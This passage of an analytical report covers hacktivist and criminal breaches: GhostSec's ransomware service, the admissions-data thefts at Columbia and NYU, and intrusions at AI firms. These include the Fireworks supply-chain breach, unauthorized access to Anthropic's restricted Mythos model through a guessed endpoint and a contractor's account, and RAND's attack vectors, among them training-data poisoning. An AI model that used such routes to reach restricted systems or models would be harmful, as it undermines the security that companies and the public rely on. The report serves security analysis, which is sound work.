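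It is difficult to know who did what in 2015 because two groups had similar names and the same enemy. The security company Cyberint (2023) dates GhostSec only to the beginning of 2022. If that is right, the people who launched the ransomware may have had little to do with the earlier campaigns, and GhostSec would be poor evidence that hacktivists gradually progress to crime. Rapid7's account of one continuous group is more common, but even then GhostSec's members could have changed while its name stayed the same.

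Before it had any ransomware, GhostSec ran a paid Telegram channel with leaked data and hacking tutorials. TheSecMaster's *ghostsec threat group* quotes the group's explanation: "Hacktivism does not pay the bills!" In July 2023 GhostSec announced a partnership with the ransomware gang Stormous to attack organisations in Cuba, and the two soon claimed to have extorted three government ministries. SOCRadar's *Dark Web Profile* (2024) found traces of collaboration between them from as early as 2022.

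In August 2023 GhostSec and Stormous joined ThreatSec, SiegedSec and Blackforums in an alliance they called the Five Families, after the Mafia. The alliance tried to extort the Cuban president's website and a Brazilian organisation called Alfa Comercial. An activist might have a political reason to attack the Cuban government, but a political reason to attack Alfa Comercial is harder to see. SOCRadar thinks the other members later expelled SiegedSec for its behaviour.

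### How the business works

Early ransomware only locked files, so a victim with good backups could restore them and refuse to pay. Gangs responded with double extortion, in which they copy the files before encrypting them and threaten to publish the copies. Backups can't prevent publication. Double extortion requires exfiltration, but a gang can be less selective about what it takes than most political thieves, because almost any confidential records will put some pressure on a victim.

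Ransomware-as-a-service splits the work between operators and affiliates. Operators write the software, run the servers and often handle negotiations. Affiliates, who are effectively customers, break into organisations, run the software there and share any ransom with the operators. GhostSec launched its own service, GhostLocker, in October 2023. It charged the first 15 affiliates $999 each and planned to raise the price to $4,999. Cyberint put GhostSec's share of each ransom at 15% and considered that fairly low. If all 15 places had sold, the fees would have totalled just under $15,000, about the same as the group's share of a single $100,000 ransom.

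This arrangement makes it harder to judge an operator's skill. GhostSec could profit from a theft that none of its members knew how to carry out, so a long list of GhostLocker victims would mainly be evidence of its affiliates' skill.

Stormous announced in October 2023 that it would use GhostLocker alongside its own software. On 24 February 2024 it announced a joint service with GhostSec, STMX_GhostLocker, with a paid option, a free option and a third for people who only wanted to sell or publish data on the groups' blog. The third option, which did not involve ransomware, gave thieves a ready-made place to publish, much as DDoSecrets had done for hackers with Russian data.

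### What GhostSec's tools could do

GhostSec advertised GhostLocker as having "military-grade" encryption and being invisible to all major antivirus products. *GhostLocker*, Širokova's analysis for Rapid7, examined one of the first public samples and found that it could not encrypt anything. The program created a key and sent it to the operators, but the developers had not written the function to encrypt the files. It reported the name of every infected computer as "hi" and left a misspelt ransom note in the Documents folder, where the victim might not notice it. It also sent the key unprotected, so even if the encryption had worked, a victim who had recorded the network traffic could probably have recovered the files.

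On 15 November 2023, less than six weeks after GhostLocker's launch, Cisco Talos discovered a rewritten version, GhostLocker 2.0, in use. The sample it analysed uploaded Word and Excel files to a server in Moscow, encrypted the originals and gave the victim seven days to make contact before the attackers would publish the data. GhostSec, or programmers working with it, could therefore build a program that stole files automatically.

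GhostLocker 2.0 was a real but limited gain for GhostSec. It copied documents from a computer that somebody had already broken into, and it could shut down chosen programs to avoid detection. It did not get the attacker into the company or work out which machines held valuable data, which were the parts of the Hacking Team breach that took Phineas Fisher weeks.

Cisco Talos also found two tools for attacking websites. The first, the GhostSec Deep Scan tool, used publicly available software libraries to collect information about a site and its technology. Its developers had left a placeholder for a check for known flaws but had not written the check. The second, GhostPresser, let an attacker who had inserted it into a WordPress site change settings and create users. GhostSec claimed to have used GhostPresser on a Canadian website. Both tools would be more useful for defacing websites than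 for moving around a company's internal network.

SOCRadar found GhostSec advertising "initial access" on Telegram, meaning a way into an organisation that somebody else could exploit. This is some evidence that the group could get into networks, but the advertisements do not show how it got that access or whether the access worked. A stolen password might have been enough. Outpost24's *zerodayx1* describes another hacktivist group that turned to ransomware. That group claimed to have broken into email accounts of Italy's interior ministry and a Lebanese political party, and Outpost24 thought it had most likely used stolen logins.

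Rapid7 concluded that GhostSec and the two other groups in its study lacked the sophistication and specialisation of leading gangs such as Cl0p and LockBit. It thought leaked ransomware builders, which let people assemble a working program from someone else's code, had probably made the groups' move into crime easier. NB65 had similarly built its ransomware from Conti's leaked code.

GhostSec probably gained more from its partners than from its own programming. Stormous brought experience with extortion and a site for publishing stolen data, which GhostSec had lacked until recently. The alliance also gave each member a larger audience and access to the others' knowledge. But there is no good evidence that GhostSec's members learned to carry out a long, hidden intrusion themselves.

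### Victims the groups named

Cisco Talos listed 17 countries where GhostSec and Stormous had attacked organisations, including India, Poland, Brazil and South Africa. It compiled the list from the groups' Telegram messages and Stormous's leak site. Neither Cisco Talos nor Rapid7 cites a victim who confirmed an attack. GhostSec's November 2023 claim to have hit Israel's Ministry of Defence also rests on its own post.

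The evidence about money is also weak. The largest ransom shown on the joint service's blog was $500,000, but Cisco Talos was not sure that anyone had paid it. The operators' 15% share would have been $75,000, enough to rent many servers, but they may have received nothing if the figure was only a demand.

Some of the attacks were probably real. The software worked by late 2023, and the lack of confirmations does not rule out real attacks, because ransomware victims often prefer to stay quiet. But the groups were advertising for affiliates, which gave them an extra reason to make the service look successful.

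### Whether crime funded the cause or replaced it

On 15 May 2024, GhostSec announced that it was giving up crime and returning to hacktivism because it had raised enough money. It passed GhostLocker and its existing customers to Stormous, which was still running a ransomware service a year later. GhostSec also offered a discount on lifetime access to its private channels and said it might launch a hacking course called "Hack Like a Ghost".

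GhostSec may have turned to crime to fund its cause. Cyberint thought that hacktivists could not otherwise afford their tools and servers, and that GhostSec's alliance with a criminal gang may have obliged it to contribute to work that did not suit its politics. GhostSec repeated its explanation in an interview with the Italian security site Red Hot Cyber, saying that "we had to commit cybercrime for a profit" to keep its operations going. It also remained politically active during the ransomware period, when it continued to claim attacks on Israeli industrial systems. Trend Micro's *Understanding Hacktivists* quotes a mission statement that called for a ceasefire and "a free Palestine".

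The other interpretation is that money became the purpose. Cisco Talos described GhostSec as financially motivated, and many of its supposed victims had no obvious connection with its causes. If GhostSec had regretted extortion, it could have shut GhostLocker down and released the keys, but it handed the operation to a gang that would continue it. In the same interview, GhostSec discussed an Italian company that had apparently tried to hire it to attack a government, and said this was the first such approach. If GhostSec took such commissions, it would be hard to distinguish from a mercenary group, even if it kept its political beliefs.

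Rapid7 treated GhostSec as an exception among the three groups because GhostSec gave a political reason for making money. The other two, KillSec and FunkSec, also moved from political attacks to ransomware-as-a-service and double extortion, but neither announced a return to political attacks.

| Group | Earlier politics | Start of ransomware | Reported scale | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
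| GhostSec | Against Islamic State, later pro-Palestinian | July 2023, with Stormous | Victims in 17 countries | GhostSec and Stormous |
| KillSec | Aligned with Anonymous | October 2023 | About 1,000 attacks, at least half successful | Police |
| FunkSec | Pro-Palestinian and hostile to the United States | December 2024 | At least 172 victims | FunkSec |

FunkSec, which claimed to have written some of its software with AI, stopped concentrating on governments and attacked schools, farms and telecommunications companies. Rapid7 saw the same change in all three groups, which began to choose victims because they were easy to compromise. Choosing easier victims brings in more money, but it gives a group little practice against well-defended targets.

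KillSec is the better-documented case, because police shut it down on 1 October 2026. *Police disrupt KillSec ransomware, arrest suspected teenage leader* (Reddick, 2026) reports that they seized five servers and made three arrests. Investigators said the group broke in mainly through flaws in cloud storage. *Police Shut Down KillSec Ransomware, Identify Alleged Teen Leader* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that police secured at least 110 terabytes of stolen data. If about 500 attacks succeeded, that averages roughly 220 gigabytes per victim, slightly more than AntiSec took from Stratfor.

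This is much stronger evidence than GhostSec's posts that a group with hacktivist origins can be involved in data theft on a very large scale. But KillSec rented its service to affiliates, who may have carried out many of the thefts. An attacker who finds badly protected cloud storage may also be able to copy the files without moving through the company's network. So stealing 110 terabytes from hundreds of victims is not equivalent to stealing one terabyte from a closely guarded server.

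KillSec's hacktivists and extortionists were also probably not the same people. The suspected main operator is a 16-year-old Romanian, according to The Straits Times' *Spanish police arrest 16-year old leader of hacker group in Europe-wide probe* (2026). Rapid7 dates KillSec to at least 2021, when the suspect was no older than 12, though police say the group emerged in 2024. Most likely, younger people joined later or took over the name, in which case KillSec's record is weak evidence of how an individual hacktivist's skills develop.

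For GhostSec, the funding interpretation fits slightly better, because the group announced that it was leaving ransomware while the business was still running. Rapid7 found only a few other groups, such as CyberVolk, that had launched ransomware services to fund their political activity. The idea that crime also trained GhostSec has much less support. Such training should have led to more ambitious political thefts after May 2024, but there is no well-documented example from 2025 or 2026. GhostSec had always publicised its attacks, so it is more likely to have been inactive or unsuccessful than to have become more discreet.

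An AI company would have more reason to worry about the partnership than about GhostLocker. A hacktivist who cannot break into a company could buy access from a criminal who already has it, or use extortion money to pay for help. However, the two might disagree about what to do with a stolen model, because the criminal could no longer demand payment for it once the hacktivist had published it.

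## The politically motivated theft of Columbia University's records in 2025

There is much better evidence for the 2025 theft of records from Columbia University in New York than for GhostSec's attacks, because the university confirmed the theft, filed notices with state authorities and later agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit. The hacker claimed to work alone and to be looking for proof that Columbia still considered race in admissions. The theft also happened in peacetime, when anyone who steals from a large American university can expect an investigation, whereas the volunteers who stole from Russian companies in 2022 had little to fear from the police at home.

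### When the intruder got in

On 24 June 2025 Columbia's students and staff lost access to email, coursework and video conferencing for several hours, according to Claims Journal's *Columbia Says Student Data Stolen by Politically Motivated Hacker* (2025). Pictures of a smiling President Trump appeared on public monitors around campus the same day, though it is unclear whether the hacker put them there. Columbia first reported a technical outage. A week later it announced in its *University Statement on IT Outage on June 24, 2025* (2025) that an intruder had caused the outage and stolen data from "a limited portion of our network".

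Columbia's lawyers gave more precise dates in a filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices*, reporting that the breach lasted 39 days, from 16 May to 24 June. They gave 8 July as the date of discovery, although Columbia had announced the theft a week earlier. Investigators may have established on 8 July that the files contained personal information.

In Bloomberg's first report, which Claims Journal ran as *Personal Data on Millions of Columbia University Applicants Stolen by Hacker* (2025), the hacker claimed to have spent more than two months building up access to the university's servers. That would put the break-in before 24 April, at least three weeks earlier than the date in the filing. Both accounts could be right if Columbia dated the breach from the first theft of files, but only the hacker's word supports the longer one. Even the shorter period, 39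 days, is a sustained intrusion, nearly as long as Phineas Fisher's 44 days at Hacking Team.

### How much the hacker took

Columbia told Maine in August 2025 that the theft had affected 868,969 people, but by May 2026 the total had risen to about 3.1 million, according to Claims Journal's *Columbia Opens Claims for $16 Million Data Breach Settlement* (2026). Some had no known connection with the university. In *An Update on the 2025 Cyber Incident* (2026), Columbia said that it had probably received their details from student recruitment services, which pass on information from people who report a test score or ask about colleges.

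Columbia acknowledged in *Updating Our Community on the Cyber Incident* (2025) that the stolen records included Social Security numbers, academic histories, financial aid information and some health information. The university found no sign that the hacker had reached patient records at its medical centre. The hacker claimed to have taken about 460 gigabytes, a figure Columbia's notices do not confirm. That would be more than twice what AntiSec took from Stratfor and almost half the reported size of Claude's weights.

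The extent of the hacker's control over the network is harder to establish. *Updating Story* (2025), published by the breach-tracking site DataBreach.com, quotes the hacker as saying that "everything was compromised". The hacker claimed control of the student records system, the system that manages staff and student accounts, and every server running virtual machines in two data centres. As proof, they supplied a list of about 350,000 Columbia network IDs. The list suggests that they had copied a user directory, but they could have done that without controlling the servers.

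The hacker's claim of complete control over Columbia's network is plausible but unproven. Columbia said the stolen data came from "a limited portion" of the network, which does not necessarily contradict the claim, because an intruder with access to a whole network can copy files from only part of it. The outage also affected several unrelated services at once, which fits broad access.

### The stated motive

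In 2023 the US Supreme Court effectively barred universities from considering race in admissions. The hacker told Bloomberg that they wanted evidence that Columbia still did so, and Columbia replied that its admissions complied with the ruling. The accusation came while the university was negotiating with the Trump administration to unfreeze $400 million in research funding.

Columbia received no demand for money, according to The Record. In late October 2026, 16 months after the outage, the university still had no evidence that the attack was financially motivated or that anyone had sold the data on the dark web.

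Lopatto argues in *This ‘violently racist’ hacker claims to be the source*, an article for The Verge, that the stated motive makes the hacker sound more respectable than they are. She found swastikas and praise for Hitler on social media accounts used to claim responsibility for the attack, and the hacker's pseudonym contains a racist slur. The repeated choice of admissions records fits the stated aim, but the posts suggest that racism was behind that aim. Either way the motive was political, so the hacker still counts as a hacktivist.

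### How the data reached journalists

The hacker gave Bloomberg a 1.6-gigabyte sample that supposedly covered 2.5 million applications. It contained no names, Social Security numbers or birth dates, so to check it, reporters found eight current and former students who had submitted 12 applications between them. All eight confirmed that their university ID codes and admissions decisions were correct. Six had applied to undergraduate programmes, and the file listed each applicant's three academic interests in the right order.

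Bloomberg later reviewed 53.6 gigabytes of the data, including bank account numbers and grades, according to Insurance Journal's *Hacked Columbia University Data Includes Banking Numbers, GPAs* (2025). Nine people, some of whom had started at Columbia in the 1990s, confirmed their own details. A forger could hardly have known these details, so the sample was almost certainly genuine. But it was only about 12% of what the hacker claimed to have, and Bloomberg could not verify the whole collection.

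*The New York Times* received its material indirectly. The hacker noticed a 2009 application from Zohran Mamdani, the 2025 Democratic nominee for mayor of New York, and mentioned it in an online chat. A writer known as Crémieux passed the record to the newspaper. It reported on 3 July that Mamdani, who was born in Uganda to a family of South Asian origin, had identified himself as both "Asian" and "Black or African American". According to Fox News, reporters had confirmed the record with Mamdani. Tani (2025) reported in *Times pushed ahead to avoid being scooped on Mamdani Columbia story* that the newspaper published just before a holiday weekend because it did not want a competitor to get the story first.

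Other journalists criticised how little the article revealed about its source. Columbia Journalism Review notes that the article at first described Crémieux only as an academic who opposed affirmative action. *The Guardian* had already identified him as Jordan Lasker, whom the *Review* calls a promoter of white supremacist views. The *Times* later added that he often writes about IQ and race. Lopatto objected that the article also left out the hacker's racism. Her criticism is fair, because a genuine record can still mislead readers who do not know why someone picked it out of millions.

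By working through journalists, the hacker gained publicity and independent confirmation without having to publish the whole collection. This approach would be less useful to someone who stole model weights, because a newspaper could report the theft but could not pick out a revealing extract from billions of numbers. Stolen email would therefore be more useful to a hacktivist who only wanted to embarrass an AI company. Anyone who wanted the public to have the model would still need to put the file online.

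### The breaches at Minnesota and New York University

The person who claimed the Columbia attack also claimed two earlier ones. In July 2023, someone on a dark web forum claimed to have taken 7 million Social Security numbers from the University of Minnesota, according to The Record's *University of Minnesota confirms data breach*. The post asked others to sort the data by race and test score. The university concluded in its *Data Incident Frequently Asked Questions* that the intruder probably got in during 2021, so the records predated the Supreme Court ruling by about two years and could not show that anyone had disobeyed it.

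MPR News (2023) reported that the University of Minnesota planned to email about 2 million people. The hacker's figure of 7 million could still be correct, because the university could email only people whose addresses it had.

On 22 March 2025 a hacker replaced the homepage of New York University (NYU) with three charts and links to four data files. The charts purported to show that the Asian and white applicants NYU admitted had higher average test scores than the Black and Hispanic ones. NYU's student newspaper, Washington Square News (2025), reported that the university called the charts "inaccurate and misleading" but did not explain what was wrong with them. Even accurate averages would be weak evidence that NYU had broken the law, because admissions officers consider much more than test scores. The newspaper also reported that after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious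 admissions, Black students' share of enrolment fell from 7% to 4% and Latino students' share from 15% to 10%.

The hacker claimed to have removed identifying details from the NYU files but did it badly. Washington Square News counted more than 3 million applicants in the files, and an expert cited in The Record's *Hacker defaces NYU website, exposing admissions data on 1 million students* found that over a million of them were identifiable. The student reporters checked the data with more than 100 applicants, a much larger test than Bloomberg's. NYU's *Notice of Data Breach* told the people affected that the intruder had taken files over five months.

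| | Minnesota | NYU | Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, according to the university | Probably 2021 | 20 October 2024 to 21 March 2025 | 16 May to 24 June 2025 |
| What alerted the university | The hacker's claim, July 2023 | The altered homepage | The outage |
| People affected | About 2 million due to receive an email | Over 1 million identifiable in the published files | About 3.1 million |
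| Where the data appeared | Online forum | NYU's own website | News reports |

All three universities seem to have learned of the theft from something the hacker did openly. Someone stealing model weights would have no reason to cause an outage or post a message before finishing the copy, so an AI company with similar monitoring might not find out until the model appeared online.

There is fairly good evidence that one person carried out all three attacks. The Minnesota and NYU hackers used the same pseudonym, and the Columbia hacker's was almost identical. All three thefts involved admissions records and the same complaint about race. Bitdefender's *Hacker Breaks into NYU Website, Publishes Data* reports that after the NYU attack, the NYU hacker wrote on X that they had done "the same thing" to Minnesota.

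But much of this evidence comes from the hacker, and anyone can copy a name. The genuine Columbia files link the person who spoke to Bloomberg only to Columbia. Unpublished records from the other two universities would better test whether the same person breached all three. A single hacker is still the most likely explanation, because an impostor would have needed to break into a major university as well as copy the name and the cause. A small group sharing the name is also possible.

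Lopatto found that the same accounts claimed attacks on the University of Mississippi and Miami University in Ohio, neither of which responded to her. The Mississippi attack involved a program that played "Dixie" when a computer restarted. The security company Palo Alto Networks concluded that whoever installed it must have had administrator privileges.

### Lawsuits and the investigation

Columbia agreed in September 2026 to settle a class action for $16,125,000. It denies wrongdoing but promised to maintain its new security measures for three years, according to Angeion Group's *In re Columbia University Data Breach Litigation*, the official settlement website. Before lawyers' fees, the fund would pay about $5 each if all 3.1 million people claimed. The final approval hearing is scheduled for 23 February 2027. NYU faced at least ten class actions, and Minnesota also reached a settlement.

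Less is known about the search for the hacker. In April 2025 the hacker wrote that, within hours of the NYU attack, police had found and shut down a device the hacker had connected through. The FBI declined to comment to The Verge that July, and Bloomberg's report on the settlement in November 2026 does not mention an arrest.

The hacker has taken some of the same risks as Jeremy Hammond, by posting constantly under one name and claiming to work in computer security. But the clues to their location conflict. Lopatto found that the hacker usually posted when it was daytime in Japan and Australia, used American spelling and had a computer apparently set to British time.

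### Why a university is easier to enter

Columbia did not explain in its July and August 2025 statements how the hacker got in, so it is hard to judge how much skill the attack took. A Columbia official said that CrowdStrike, the security company the university had hired, considered the attacker "highly sophisticated". That description also makes the university look less careless. The hacker told The Verge that universities have "basically the most vulnerable networks that exist in my experience". This remark deserves some weight because hackers usually have more to gain by making their victims sound hard to breach. The hacker also said that the NYU attack had not required advanced techniques.

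A university has to give accounts to thousands of students, many of whom arrive or leave each year and use their own computers. Its departments often run separate systems, some of them old. Each additional account or old server gives an intruder another possible way in. Staff in admissions, financial aid and other offices need student records, and the university may keep those records for decades, as Minnesota did with a database that went back to 1989. Lopatto adds that universities generally spend less on security than private companies.

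After its breach, the University of Minnesota reduced the number of people with access to sensitive information, expanded multi-factor authentication and increased its monitoring. Far fewer people need access to model weights than to university records, so an AI company can apply the same measures to its weights from the beginning without shutting out thousands of people who need the files for their work.

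The hacker's claim to have controlled Columbia's account system is a warning for AI companies, because an intruder who controls the system that grants permissions may be able to add themselves to the list of people allowed to open a restricted file. Limiting access to a short list of people protects model weights only if the company's ordinary administrators cannot change the list on their own. A rule that two people must approve access has a similar weakness, since an intruder who controls two employees' accounts could approve their own request.

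## What intruders have taken from AI companies short of model weights

The short access lists that protect model weights do not cover the rest of what an AI company owns. Like Columbia, an AI company has staff messages, customer records and suppliers with their own access, and intruders have reached all three at various AI companies since 2023. None of the intruders in the cases below is a known hacktivist. OpenAI thought its intruder was a private individual, a group of enthusiasts used one of Anthropic's restricted models, and a criminal gang stole from the AI supplier Fireworks. A hacktivist could have used the same weaknesses, but the results would have varied widely in political value.

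### Customer data held by suppliers

Customer data is probably the easiest of these assets to reach, because companies give copies to suppliers and depend on the suppliers' security. In October 2026, intruders twice broke into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers.

*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. Investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that wanted money and took billing information and "secrets", the keys and passwords that let people or programs into other systems. On 23 October, somebody attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. A day later, the intruders went through that provider to Fireworks' development machines and ran their own program, which exposed more customer data. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks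 AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the second breach involved tens of thousands of files and that Fireworks did not name those responsible.

Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks. David (2026) explains in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data there. Uber's alerts never went off, presumably because the logins looked normal. Uber notified close to 150,000 drivers, according to Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026).

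Notion, which makes workplace software, used Fireworks to sort customers' conversations with its AI assistant. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that the breach affected fewer than 1% of its workspaces. For most of those, the stolen transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or where they came from. Fireworks first told Notion on 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected Fireworks the next morning and deleted its data there a day later. Fireworks did not warn until 6 November that the intruders might also have real customer data, and by then Notion could do nothing about any copies they had.

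Publishing the Uber records would do little for a political cause. The drivers would suffer most, as Stratfor's customers did when AntiSec published their card numbers. Chat transcripts would attract more attention, because people confide in AI assistants and may not know that a supplier holds a copy. However, reporters confirmed the Columbia files by asking the people in them, and they could do that with unlabelled transcripts only if users had typed identifying details. Notion advised affected customers to change any passwords they had pasted into its assistant.

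The criminals probably had little interest in the conversations. Fireworks linked its breaches to a wave of "LLMjacking", in which thieves take over an organisation's paid access to AI models and often resell it. Google's investigators found victims with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. Some of these groups specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others, so a hacktivist with money might be able to buy it.

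Other suppliers, including WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev, had similar breaches that autumn (Arghire, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, 2026). Hugging Face, which hosts models for many developers, was breached in July, but by OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

The first Fireworks breach comes close to a theft of weights. Claims Journal reports that it affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. A supplier that runs a model on its own machines has to hold the weights, unlike a contractor who only sends it questions. Many of the models on Fireworks' machines are open-weight, so a thief gains nothing by copying them. The incomplete models were probably versions that customers were still adapting for their own use. They may have been valuable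 to their owners, but neither Greig nor Claims Journal reports that a leading developer's private model was among them.

### Internal messages

An outsider usually has to get into a company's own systems to read staff messages, although a single employee's account may be enough. In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a *New York Times* report reprinted by The Star, relies on two anonymous people familiar with the breach. They said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI.

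According to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), OpenAI executives told staff about the breach of the company's internal forum at a meeting in April 2023, and also told the board. They decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known links to any foreign state, and they did not inform the FBI.

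"Private individual" could describe a hacktivist, but the hacker's behaviour suggests otherwise. A hacktivist would normally have wanted people to know, yet the details stayed out of the press for about 15 months after the staff meeting. OpenAI's belief about the hacker is also hard to assess, because the *Times* report gives no evidence for it and a company that has not involved the police has limited means of identifying an intruder.

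The breach caused an argument inside OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked there on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him. He said it was for leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. A spokesperson for the company said his security concerns had not led to it.

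A hacktivist with the forum's contents could have embarrassed OpenAI in 2023 by publishing employees' messages and revealing the breach. It is uncertain how much the messages would have hurt the company. HBGary Federal's archive caused a scandal because executives had discussed dirty tricks in it, and a forum for technical discussion is less likely to contain anything so damaging. The press coverage was more about OpenAI's security and its silence than about anything the hacker had read.

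OpenAI's silence also suggests that the public record may be incomplete. The company saw no need to announce the breach because no customer data was involved, and a theft of weights might not involve customer data either. The second *International AI Safety Report* found no publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025, but this is weaker evidence that none had occurred than it would be if companies announced every breach.

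### Source code

The OpenAI hacker did not get the code behind the company's systems. The Fireworks breach came closer to a theft of code, through another customer, Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers. David reports that a key Cursor had issued to Fireworks gave access to stored coding-agent traces, which are records of the steps an AI agent takes while writing software. These traces often include parts of the code the agent is working on, so the intruders may have seen fragments of many programs, though fragments are much less useful than a company's complete source code.

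The traces also contained credentials that nobody had removed. These led to a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in Cursor's stored copy of its extension marketplace. A programmer who installed a tampered extension could run an attacker's code, so the theft from Fireworks created a risk for people who may never have heard of the company.

An AI company's code would interest competitors and security researchers more than the general public. Criminals could immediately use the exploits in Hacking Team's files, whereas much of an AI company's code is for training and running models on very large computers. A hacktivist might still find something embarrassing in the code, such as undisclosed rules about what a model may discuss, though a journalist would probably need an expert's help to explain it. Publishing the code could also help other attackers find flaws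 in the company's systems.

### Access to a restricted model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws to release generally. It gave about 40 companies access so that they could fix their own systems first. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. The article relies on an anonymous source and documentation that Bloomberg's reporters saw.

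The group met in a private channel on the chat service Discord, where members look for information about unreleased models. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's report that the group's methods included using bots to search GitHub, a code-sharing site, for details that AI companies had left exposed. Bloomberg's source, a member of the group, worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work, according to a Bloomberg passage that tymoteusz quoted online.

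The group still had to find Mythos, so it made an educated guess at the model's online address from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. A breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps several leading developers train their models, had revealed that format. Kyars (2026) traces the Mercor breach to a compromise of LiteLLM, open-source software that connects programs to AI models. A weakness in shared software thus exposed a supplier's files, which helped a different group find a model at a company the original attackers may not have had in mind.

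The guess required some ingenuity but probably little technical skill, and it might have been useless without the contractor's access. The case is therefore weak evidence that outsiders can break into a leading AI company, but much better evidence that a person with a legitimate account can help a group get more access than the employer intended. The former police officers in ByPol similarly helped the Cyber Partisans with their inside knowledge.

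Anthropic said it was investigating the unauthorized access to Mythos and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group was still using the model about two weeks after it got in. The group could send requests to Mythos, but nobody reported that it had copied the weights, so "leaked" is misleading. Anthropic could end the group's access by closing an account or changing a setting, but it could not take back a copied file that way.

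Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* quotes Bloomberg's source as saying the members were "interested in playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them". The source had an obvious reason to play down the harm, but there were no reports that the group had used Mythos for attacks.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. This is a reasonable criticism of relying on a list of approved companies. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model, which does not follow. Chinese intelligence has far more resources than a Discord group, but the group succeeded because one member happened to have the right job.

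A hacktivist with the same access could have embarrassed Anthropic with a few screenshots. The company had publicly said that Mythos was dangerous in the wrong hands, so proof that strangers were using it would have been an effective protest that anyone could understand. But the hacktivist would have had no model to publish, and the screenshots might have identified the contractor who supplied the access.

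The stakes of such access have risen quickly. In 2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told *The New York Times* that the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else had it. Less than two years later, Anthropic was restricting Mythos because it feared what people could do with it.

### Research methods

An outsider would struggle to collect all of a leading company's research methods, but the company would also struggle to keep every one of them secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (July 2026), calls such methods algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. An insight may concern how to train a model, improve it after the main training, or run it more cheaply.

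Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone who stole two years' worth of these improvements would need about an eighth of the computing power to get the same result.

Unlike a set of weights, an insight may exist in code, a slide, a chat message and several people's memories, so protecting one copy leaves the others exposed. It can also be very small. Participants in RAND's research said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which lets a model calculate how strongly each word relates to the others, could leak through an overheard phone call. Limiting outgoing data would not prevent that, nor would requiring two people to approve access to a file.

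In 2012, the hacktivist Donncha O'Cearrbhail secretly recorded a police conference call about Anonymous after an Irish officer had forwarded work messages to a personal account. AI researchers who do the same would run a similar risk.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, meaning ways of obtaining an insight, in nine categories. They took 38 from RAND's earlier work on weights and added six that apply mainly to ideas:

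- drawing information out of employees in conversation
- recruiting or exploiting former employees
- surveillance from outside the company
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later gives secrets away

The 44 vectors range from a stolen password to a military takeover, so their number does not measure risk. The experts' ratings of each vector are more useful. The experts judged several feasible even for the weakest of RAND's five classes of attacker, roughly an individual with limited expertise, a few days and up to $1,000. These included exposed credentials, badly configured systems, former employees, tampered software components and social engineering (tricking people into helping).

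All of these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Hacktivists have long exploited such mistakes, as they did at rootkit.com, Stratfor and the Russian bank PSCB. Programmers make similar mistakes. RAND cites an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub contain an unprotected password or key.

These ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates of success. Twenty people took part, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Most were security specialists, and RAND counted only one as an expert in AI research. They were well placed to judge how attacks work, but perhaps less able to judge how much a precaution would slow researchers down.

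RAND's main defence is compartmentalisation, which divides knowledge so that no single person or system holds all of it. RAND's five insight security levels correspond to its five classes of attacker, and each level adds to the one below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | How the company divides knowledge | Other measures at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | No formal division | Multi-factor authentication and intrusion detection |
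| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it | Device encryption and exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people | No personal devices for research, and monitoring for insider threats |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading states | Encryption separates the compartments | Two-person access to the most sensitive insights, and strict travel rules |
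| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Nobody works in more than one top compartment | No remote work on protected insights, and living quarters on site |

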